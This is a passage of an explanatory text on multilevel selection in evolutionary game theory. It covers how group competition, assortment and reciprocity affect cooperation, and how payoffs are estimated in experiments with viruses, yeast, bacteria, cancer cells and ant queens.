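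Between r = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the threshold for raising cooperation above its within-group level doesn't change. More assortment reduces the loss of cooperators in the best groups, but it also raises the payoff of the groups they compete with, those at the interior equilibrium. For any game in this range, the threshold is θ(S + T − R − P)/(R − S), which doesn't depend on r. Cooney describes the threshold as vanishing when cooperation becomes dominant, but his formula gives this constant value. The possible gain in cooperation vanishes instead, because the equilibrium approaches full cooperation.

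Group competition and assortment can together sustain cooperation when neither could alone. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma with θ = 1, defection takes over at λ = 0.8 without assortment, and also at r = 0.3 without group competition. With both, the average payoff is 2, halfway between the payoffs of a group of defectors and a group of cooperators. Reciprocity with q = 0.3 gives the same result.

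Both mechanisms can also remove the shadow of lower-level selection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7 and S = 0, the best group without either mechanism has five-sixths cooperators. The all-cooperator group becomes the best at r = 1/3 with assortment and at q = 0.2 with reciprocity. Smaller positive values of r or q reduce the shadow but do not remove it. At r = 0.2, the best group has 92 per cent cooperators, and the most common groups under very strong competition have 83 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without assortment.

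The shadow disappears because mixed groups get worse, while all-cooperator groups still earn 3. Mixed encounters have the highest total payoff in this game, and assortment makes them rarer. The highest possible average payoff therefore falls from 3.08 without assortment to 3.02 at r = 0.2 and 3 at r = 1/3. Cooney says that assortment raises this maximum, but his own formula for G gives these lower numbers. He correctly finds that reciprocity lowers it. In both cases the population still gains, because its payoff gets closer to the lower maximum.

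### When groups play different games

So far, every group has played the same game, but groups may differ in their rules, and a rule can spread when the groups that have it multiply faster. The comparison of growth rates extends to this case if groups pass on their rules when they copy themselves. Groups of each kind that are close to full cooperation grow at a rate of λR − θ(T − R), calculated with that kind's payoffs. The kind with the highest rate takes over in the long run, unless all-defector groups grow faster still.

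Suppose that some groups have a rule that lowers T from 5 to 3.5, for example by paying a guard, and that the rule costs every member k, whatever that member does. With θ = 1, the highest cost at which the rule spreads is:

| λ | Highest cost k | Groups it has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | All-defector groups |
| 0.5 | 1 | All-defector groups |
| 1 | 1.5 | Both, at equal growth rates |
| 2 | 0.75 | Cooperative groups without the rule |
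| 10 | 0.15 | Cooperative groups without the rule |

Rules that protect cooperation but lower their members' payoffs spread most easily when group competition is of intermediate strength. If competition is weak, even groups with the rule lose their cooperators too fast. If competition is strong, cooperation survives without the rule, and groups that don't have it gain the advantage. The calculation assumes that members can't avoid the loss in payoff. If they can, bearing this loss is itself a form of cooperation that selection within the group undermines.

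By the same reasoning, competition favours assortment (r), the tendency of group members to associate with their own type, because raising r increases the growth rate of nearly all-cooperator groups by θ(T − P) per unit of r. In the running example, the game within groups would then move from a Prisoner's Dilemma through coexistence to cooperation dominance, where further assortment brings no more advantage. This process can begin only while some cooperators remain, because all-defector groups earn 1 whatever their r, so competition between them doesn't favour any particular value.

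New types of individual can also change the outcome. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* models groups of social and asocial individuals. More social groups are more likely to survive, but asocial individuals reproduce faster within each group. In this model, the appearance of cheaters can help cooperators survive in the long run, and in some cases the cooperators can't survive without them.

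### How each change affects the results

The table gives the effect of each change on the running Prisoner's Dilemma and on the upper limit to average payoff.

| Change | Condition for cooperation | Limit on average payoff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups that split rarely | Coexistence for m/n above 1/2, dominance above 1 | Still R, because groups are mostly uniform | Approximation for weak selection |
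| Migration into very large groups | None; cooperation dies out at any λ | Falls to P | Follows from the equation |
| Migration into small groups | All-cooperator groups must multiply faster than migrants take them over | Not studied | Rough estimate |
| Competition between neighbours (continuous game) | Selection must act on the choice of neighbour | Not studied | Simulation |
| Contests between pairs | λ > 2θ if the better group always wins, higher otherwise | Applies to success in fights, and payoff can exceed R | Extinction below the threshold proved, survival above it simulated for the S-shaped rule |
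| Assortment within groups | λ > θ(1 − 2r) up to r = 1/3 | Still R, which becomes the best possible payoff if r is high enough | Formula for steady states |
| Reciprocity within groups | λ > θ(1 − 2q) up to q = 1/2, then any λ above 0 | Still R, which becomes the best possible payoff at a lower q than r | Formula for steady states |
| Groups with different rules | The fastest-growing kind of group must be a cooperative one | R of the winning kind | Comparison of growth rates |

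## Measuring which game a real population plays

The four payoffs determine the class of a game and the group optimum, and together with the tail exponent θ they determine the threshold λ*. In a living population, researchers have to estimate the payoffs from growth or survival. Most who have tried this used microbes, which reproduce quickly and are easy to mix in any proportion.

### From cell counts to payoffs

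In the basic experiment, researchers mix the two types in several proportions, for example 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent cooperators, and count both types at the beginning and the end. They tell the types apart with a marker such as a fluorescent protein. They also compete marked and unmarked individuals of the same type to check that the marker itself has no effect.

Under the replicator equation, the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows at a rate equal to the cooperator advantage, so

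cooperator advantage ≈ ln(ratio at the end / ratio at the start) / duration

Suppose a culture grows from 100 cooperators and 900 defectors to 1,000 and 8,000. The ratio of cooperators to defectors has risen from 1/9 to 1/8, so the cooperators' advantage over the whole experiment is ln(9/8) ≈ 0.12. A straight line fitted to the advantages measured in cultures with different starting fractions x of cooperators gives S − P at x = 0 and R − T at x = 1. The signs of these two values determine which of the four outcomes applies.

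Researchers need a separate growth rate for each type to find the payoffs, because the ratio alone doesn't determine them. As x goes from 0 to 1, a cooperator's growth rate goes from S to R and a defector's goes from P to T. Researchers can measure R and P directly in pure cultures, but they have to extrapolate S and T, which are the growth rates of a lone individual among members of the other type.

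Measuring the group payoff G(x) requires a second series of cultures that start at the same density with different mixes. Here only the growth of the whole group matters. If payoffs are growth rates, G is the logarithm of the growth factor per unit of time. A group with an average payoff of 3 then ends up 7.4 times as large after one unit as a group with an average of 1, not three times as large.

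### Errors near the two ends

The test needs the signs at x = 0 and x = 1, where the data are weakest. With the five mixes above and the same error at each, the fitted line is about twice as uncertain at the ends as in the middle. Mixes closer to the ends would help, but the rare type is then hard to count. The table gives the standard error of the cooperator advantage over one experiment if counting is the only source of error:

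| Cooperators in the mix | 500 cells counted each time | 100,000 cells counted each time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.045 |

If the true value of S − P is −0.1, a count of 500 cells at 1 per cent cooperators will give the wrong sign almost half the time, making a Prisoner's Dilemma look like a Hawk-Dove game. Getting the sign of T − R wrong when almost all the cells are cooperators makes it look like a Stag Hunt.

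More cells don't help if the advantage isn't linear in x. In the earlier five-person game with a threshold of three contributors, all-defection is stable, and a population with many cooperators settles at 76 per cent cooperators. The advantage is 0.06 at 30 per cent cooperators, 0.18 at 50 per cent and 0.06 at 70 per cent. A straight line fitted to these three points is flat and positive, which would wrongly imply that cooperation dominates.

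A slower check, which needs no fitted line, is to start populations from different mixes of the two types and see where they end up. They converge on the same mix if the types coexist. If the game is bistable, they end up all one type or all the other, depending on where they started.

### Density and duration

Yeast shows why the total density has to be the same in every mix. Some yeast cells make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, which cells use more efficiently than sucrose. Much of this sugar drifts away to other cells, so cells that don't make the enzyme can live off those that do. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* reports that when both kinds grew together on plates, the producers gained at low density, because the non-producers were too far away to benefit, and the non-producers gained at high density. If density rose with the share of producers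 across a series of mixes, the resulting line would be misleading because it would combine the effects of density and share.

*Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* points out that much of the theory assumes a roughly constant population size during competition, which need not hold in an experiment. In a long run, the mix of types also moves away from its starting value, and the food eventually runs out. For the *E. coli* cultures described earlier, G(x) would have looked nearly flat by then. In a very short run, the difference between the types may still be smaller than the counting error.

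### A virus in a Prisoner's Dilemma

*Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* reports the second of two experiments with φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Viruses in the same host cell share the proteins made there, so a virus can exploit the others by contributing less and taking more. In the first experiment, published in 1999, the researchers compared the original virus with one that had evolved in conditions where several viruses usually infected each cell. They mixed the two in five proportions, from 10 to 90 per cent, with five viruses per bacterium and four replicates of each mix.

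The evolved virus did better at every fraction. Its fitness relative to the original was 1.99 when it was rare and 1.28 when it was common, both by extrapolation. The second number means that P is greater than S, but it doesn't give either of them. To find P, the researchers let each type infect bacteria separately and only then mixed the infected cells, so that no cell contained both. The evolved virus now reproduced only 0.83 times as well as the original, with a standard error of 0.05. With R set to 1, this gives:

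| | Against the original virus | Against the evolved virus |
|---|---|---|
| Original virus | R = 1 | S = 0.83/1.28 = 0.65 |
| Evolved virus | T = 1.99 | P = 0.83 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. R exceeds P by more than three standard errors, and the sign of S − P depends only on a short extrapolation from 90 to 100 per cent. The pairwise game is a simplification, though, because each bacterium received about five viruses.

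Because S + T is 2.64, more than 2R, a group does best with about 60 per cent original viruses if the payoffs are linear. Its average payoff is then 1.13, compared with 1 for a group of only original viruses. With assortment, the original virus would persist when r is above 0.51 and take over when r is above 0.85. This fits the finding that viruses which mostly infected cells alone, and so reproduced among their own copies, did not evolve lower fitness.

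A different defector can put the same virus in another class. Some φ6-like viruses produce defective particles that have lost most of their genes and can multiply only in cells that also contain complete viruses. P is then 0, which is less than S, and the two types coexist. In their second experiment, the φ6 researchers let the virus evolve in single infections, which favour cooperation, and then measured the payoffs again. The new payoffs implied that cooperators and cheats would coexist.

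### Yeast and shared sugar

In 2009, Jeff Gore and colleagues grew invertase producers and non-producers in competition. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a producer captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases, and the two strains settled into a stable mix under most conditions. MIT News quotes Gore as saying that the starting mix made no difference. The game therefore belongs to the coexistence class, and the researchers call it a Snowdrift game.

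*Games microbes play*, a conference abstract on the same work, attributes coexistence to a nonlinear benefit. If growth rose in proportion to sugar, the 1 per cent of its sugar that a producer keeps would add the same amount to growth at every mix of strains, and one strain would always win. Suppose instead that growth rises with the square root of the sugar a cell receives, and that a cell in a culture of only producers receives one unit. A little private sugar then adds much more to growth when shared sugar is scarce than when it is plentiful.

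| Cost of making invertase | Producers' advantage when rare | Producers' advantage when common | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.096 | 0.001 | Producers take over |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.015 | Coexistence at 6% producers |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.195 | Non-producers take over |

*Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* lists the same three outcomes for yeast, and which one occurs depends on how much fitness producers lose by making invertase and what share of the sugar they capture. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* also reports that producers spread when they keep more of the sugar.

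The fitness lost by making the enzyme is hard to measure. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* gives 0.35 per cent for cells forced to make it. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found a 4 per cent advantage for non-producers when glucose was scarce and there was no sucrose to digest. In a ten-generation competition that starts with equal numbers, counting 500 cells is just enough to detect a 4 per cent difference, but detecting a 0.35 per cent difference takes more than 50,000.

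MacLean and colleagues also measured the yield of whole groups. They grew yeast on plates with 2 per cent sucrose, starting with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent producers, and counted the cells once the sugar had run out. Mixed groups yielded the most cells. In separate competitions, the two strains had equal fitness at about 38 per cent producers when they were well mixed, and at about 46 per cent when they were more segregated.

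A computer model based on yeast metabolism suggested why groups grow better with some non-producers. When nearly all cells make invertase, glucose appears in one large burst, and yeast uses glucose wastefully when it is abundant. The cells also keep making the enzyme after the sucrose is gone. With some non-producers, glucose appears more slowly and supports more growth. As the model predicted, the advantage of mixed groups disappeared at 0.01 per cent sucrose, where yeast wastes little glucose, and in well-shaken flasks, where all cells share the sugar equally.

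MacLean and colleagues express the result as the condition S + T > 2R, but they consider a payoff matrix too crude for their yeast because costs and benefits change with the proportion of producers and over time. Taken at face value, their results also suggest that a two-person version of the game would be Leader (T > S > R > P) rather than Snowdrift. Their model predicts that groups at the equilibrium outgrow groups of only producers. In a two-person game this requires S > R, because a producer's payoff at the equilibrium is a weighted average of R and S.

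### Lung-cancer cells with and without a drug

The method works even if neither type is a cooperator. In a 2019 experiment, researchers grew lung-cancer cells sensitive to the drug alectinib together with resistant ones. They grew six replicates of each of eight starting ratios in four environments: with or without the drug, and with or without fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells found in tumours). They photographed the cultures every four hours for five days. For each type, plotting growth rate against starting ratio gave two of the four payoffs.

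With fibroblasts and no drug, the game was Leader, and the two types could coexist. In the other three environments it was Deadlock, and the resistant cells would take over. They had the advantage even without the drug, although resistance often puts cells at a disadvantage when they don't need it. ecancer's *Advancing therapy by measuring the games cancer cells play* explains that a drug that kills sensitive cells selects for resistant ones, so the team is looking for ways to change the game between the cells instead.

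In *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?*, Garjani, Dubbeldam and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same data. The original analysis used only the ratio of the two types, but they also modelled the total number of cells. Their model includes a growth rate and a maximum density for each type, and coefficients for how strongly each type slows the other. Coexistence then depends on whether each type can grow while rare when the other is at its maximum density, which is the two-sign test applied to a crowded culture.

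A crowded culture can give a different result from a sparse one. Suppose types A and B have the same maximum density, but A grows 20 per cent faster when there is plenty of room. Suppose also that an additional B cell slows A three times as much as an additional A cell slows B, and 1.5 times as much as an additional A cell slows A. A short experiment at low density would show A winning at every mix, but B would take over in the long run.

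Like the old analysis, the new one found that, for the cancer cells, fibroblasts allow coexistence and the drug leads to exclusion. Fibroblasts changed how the two types affected each other but not their growth rates or maximum densities. The data were not enough to distinguish between three common growth models, so the class of outcome is better established than the equations behind it.

### Experiments at both levels

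Three studies each measured both selection within groups and the success of whole groups in the same organism. Chuang and colleagues experimented with *E. coli*, de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier studied swarming bacteria (*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, 2013), and Shaffer, Sasaki and colleagues studied ant queens (*The foundress's dilemma*, 2016).

| Study | Within groups | Between groups | Combined effect |
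|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang | Measured at 12 mixes in 21 trials | Growth of each culture measured | Measured by pooling the cultures |
| de Vargas Roditi and colleagues | Measured at many mixes | Colony size measured | Calculated |
| Shaffer and colleagues | Survival of queens measured | Survival of nests measured | Simulated |

Chuang and colleagues first set the composition of the groups by hand, then left it to chance. They diluted a mixture so strongly that each of 288 small cultures started from only a few cells, let the cultures grow with the antibiotic for 12 hours, pooled them, and started again. With two to three founders per culture on average, producers rose from 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in five rounds. By the earlier formula, the assortment r is 0.58 for an average of two founders and 0.43 for three. When the researchers varied the number of founders in a single round,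 producers gained only if there were few enough founders.

De Vargas Roditi and colleagues studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which spreads across soft surfaces by secreting a lubricant that all cells in the colony can use. They engineered a strain whose lubricant production is controlled by the amount of a sugar in the medium, and mixed it with cells that make no lubricant. After 24 hours, the producers' share had fallen in every mixture. Colonies with more producers grew larger, but the gain levelled off when the producers' share was above about one half.

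The researchers then calculated what would happen if many such colonies competed and mixed. When producers make up half of all cells, they gain if r exceeds 0.53. To take over, they need an r above 0.84, because additional producers add little to colonies that already have many. If founders landed at random, this would require an average of only 0.65 founding cells per colony. Between the two values, producers and non-producers can coexist. Repeating the calculation with the measured colonies instead of the fitted curves gave similar results, but the researchers didn't let the colonies compete.

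Wild *P. aeruginosa* avoids most of the fitness loss by making the lubricant only when it has carbon to spare. In the same experiment, wild cells had a slight advantage over non-producers within colonies, and colony size increased with their share. The calculation predicted that selection would favour them at every r. Although both strains produce the same substance, the engineered strain plays a game where defection dominates, and the wild strain plays something close to a Prisoner's Delight.

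Group selection is harder to study in animals. Queens of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus* usually start nests alone, but in some places unrelated queens start them together. Shaffer and colleagues kept queens alone, in pairs and in groups of six for 60 days. Some groups came entirely from a population where queens start nests together, and others included one queen from a population where they start nests alone.

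The comparison by origin was not clear-cut, because queens from the cooperative population survived as well in mixed groups as in pure ones. The researchers therefore reclassified the queens by whether they attacked others. In groups of six, attackers outlived their nestmates, and in 15 of the 27 nests with fighting, the most aggressive queen was the last survivor. Groups without aggressive queens lasted longer than groups with them. This is the expected conflict between the individual and group levels, but the researchers chose this classification after the first analysis.

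The experiment doesn't determine which class of game the queens play, because it didn't vary the number of aggressive queens per group. Shaffer and colleagues treated the fights as closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than to a Hawk-Dove game. In their simulations, tolerant queens took over only if colonies competed with neighbours over a large enough area, and at higher densities a smaller area was enough. The field data fit this result, with 11.9 colonies per hectare where joint founding is common and 9.1 where it is rare. But with only one site of each kind, any other difference between the sites could explain why joint founding is more common at one of them. *Cooperation among unrelated ant queens provides persistent growth and survival benefits* reports that the advantages of joint founding last beyond the founding stage.

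### Testing the threshold and the shadow

None of these experiments tested the threshold λ* or the shadow of lower-level selection. Chuang and colleagues mixed all groups after every round, so their groups were trait groups rather than groups that last and reproduce. Some of their cultures also contained only producers. With 10 per cent producers and an average of two founders per culture, about nine of the 288 cultures would have started that way. When some groups start with only producers, the tail exponent θ is 0 and the two-level equation has no threshold. Cooney mentions the ants and the yeast as examples of conflict between levels, not as tests of his equation. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (2025) compared its predictions with simulations, including one of a bacterial biofilm, rather than with living cells.

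A direct test could use plates of small cultures. Each culture would grow for a fixed time and then fill wells on the next plate without mixing with other cultures. If payoffs are growth rates, filling wells in proportion to final size corresponds to λ = 1. For other values of λ, the number of wells would have to be proportional to e^(λG), with G measured per round.

The copies would have to be large. If a culture has one defector per 1,000 cells and researchers transfer 1,000 cells, the copy contains no defector 37 per cent of the time. Losing the defectors creates an all-cooperator group and removes the threshold that the experiment is meant to find. A transfer of 100,000 cells would carry about 100 defectors and almost never contain none.

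The number of groups limits how long the test can run. The best of N groups starts with a defector fraction of about N^(−1/θ), and defectors take it over after roughly ln N / (θ(T − R)) units of time. For 1,000 groups in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, this is 6.9 units at θ = 1/2, 3.5 at θ = 1 and 1.7 at θ = 2. Ten times as many groups would make each time only a third longer. Researchers would therefore have to compare the results with the equation's predictions for the first few units of time, not with its long-run outcome. The clearest comparison would use the same strains and the same λ on two sets of plates that differ only in how rare nearly pure cooperator cultures are at the start. At λ = 2, for instance, cooperation should survive with θ = 1 but not with θ = 3.

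The payoffs must also be measured precisely. For the φ6 virus, the formula θ(T − R)/(R − P) gives a threshold of 5.8θ, but R and P are so close that the standard error of P alone makes any value from 4.5θ to 8.3θ plausible.

To test the shadow, researchers need a game in which mixed groups do best but all-cooperator groups still do better than groups at the within-group equilibrium. If the yeast game is Leader, it fails the second condition and, by the comparison of growth rates, no amount of group competition should raise producers above their equilibrium share. The φ6 payoffs meet both conditions. Even under very strong competition between cultures, the average payoff should stay below 1, although the best mixed culture would reach 1.13. Distinguishing these values would require a standard error well below the published measurement's 0.05.
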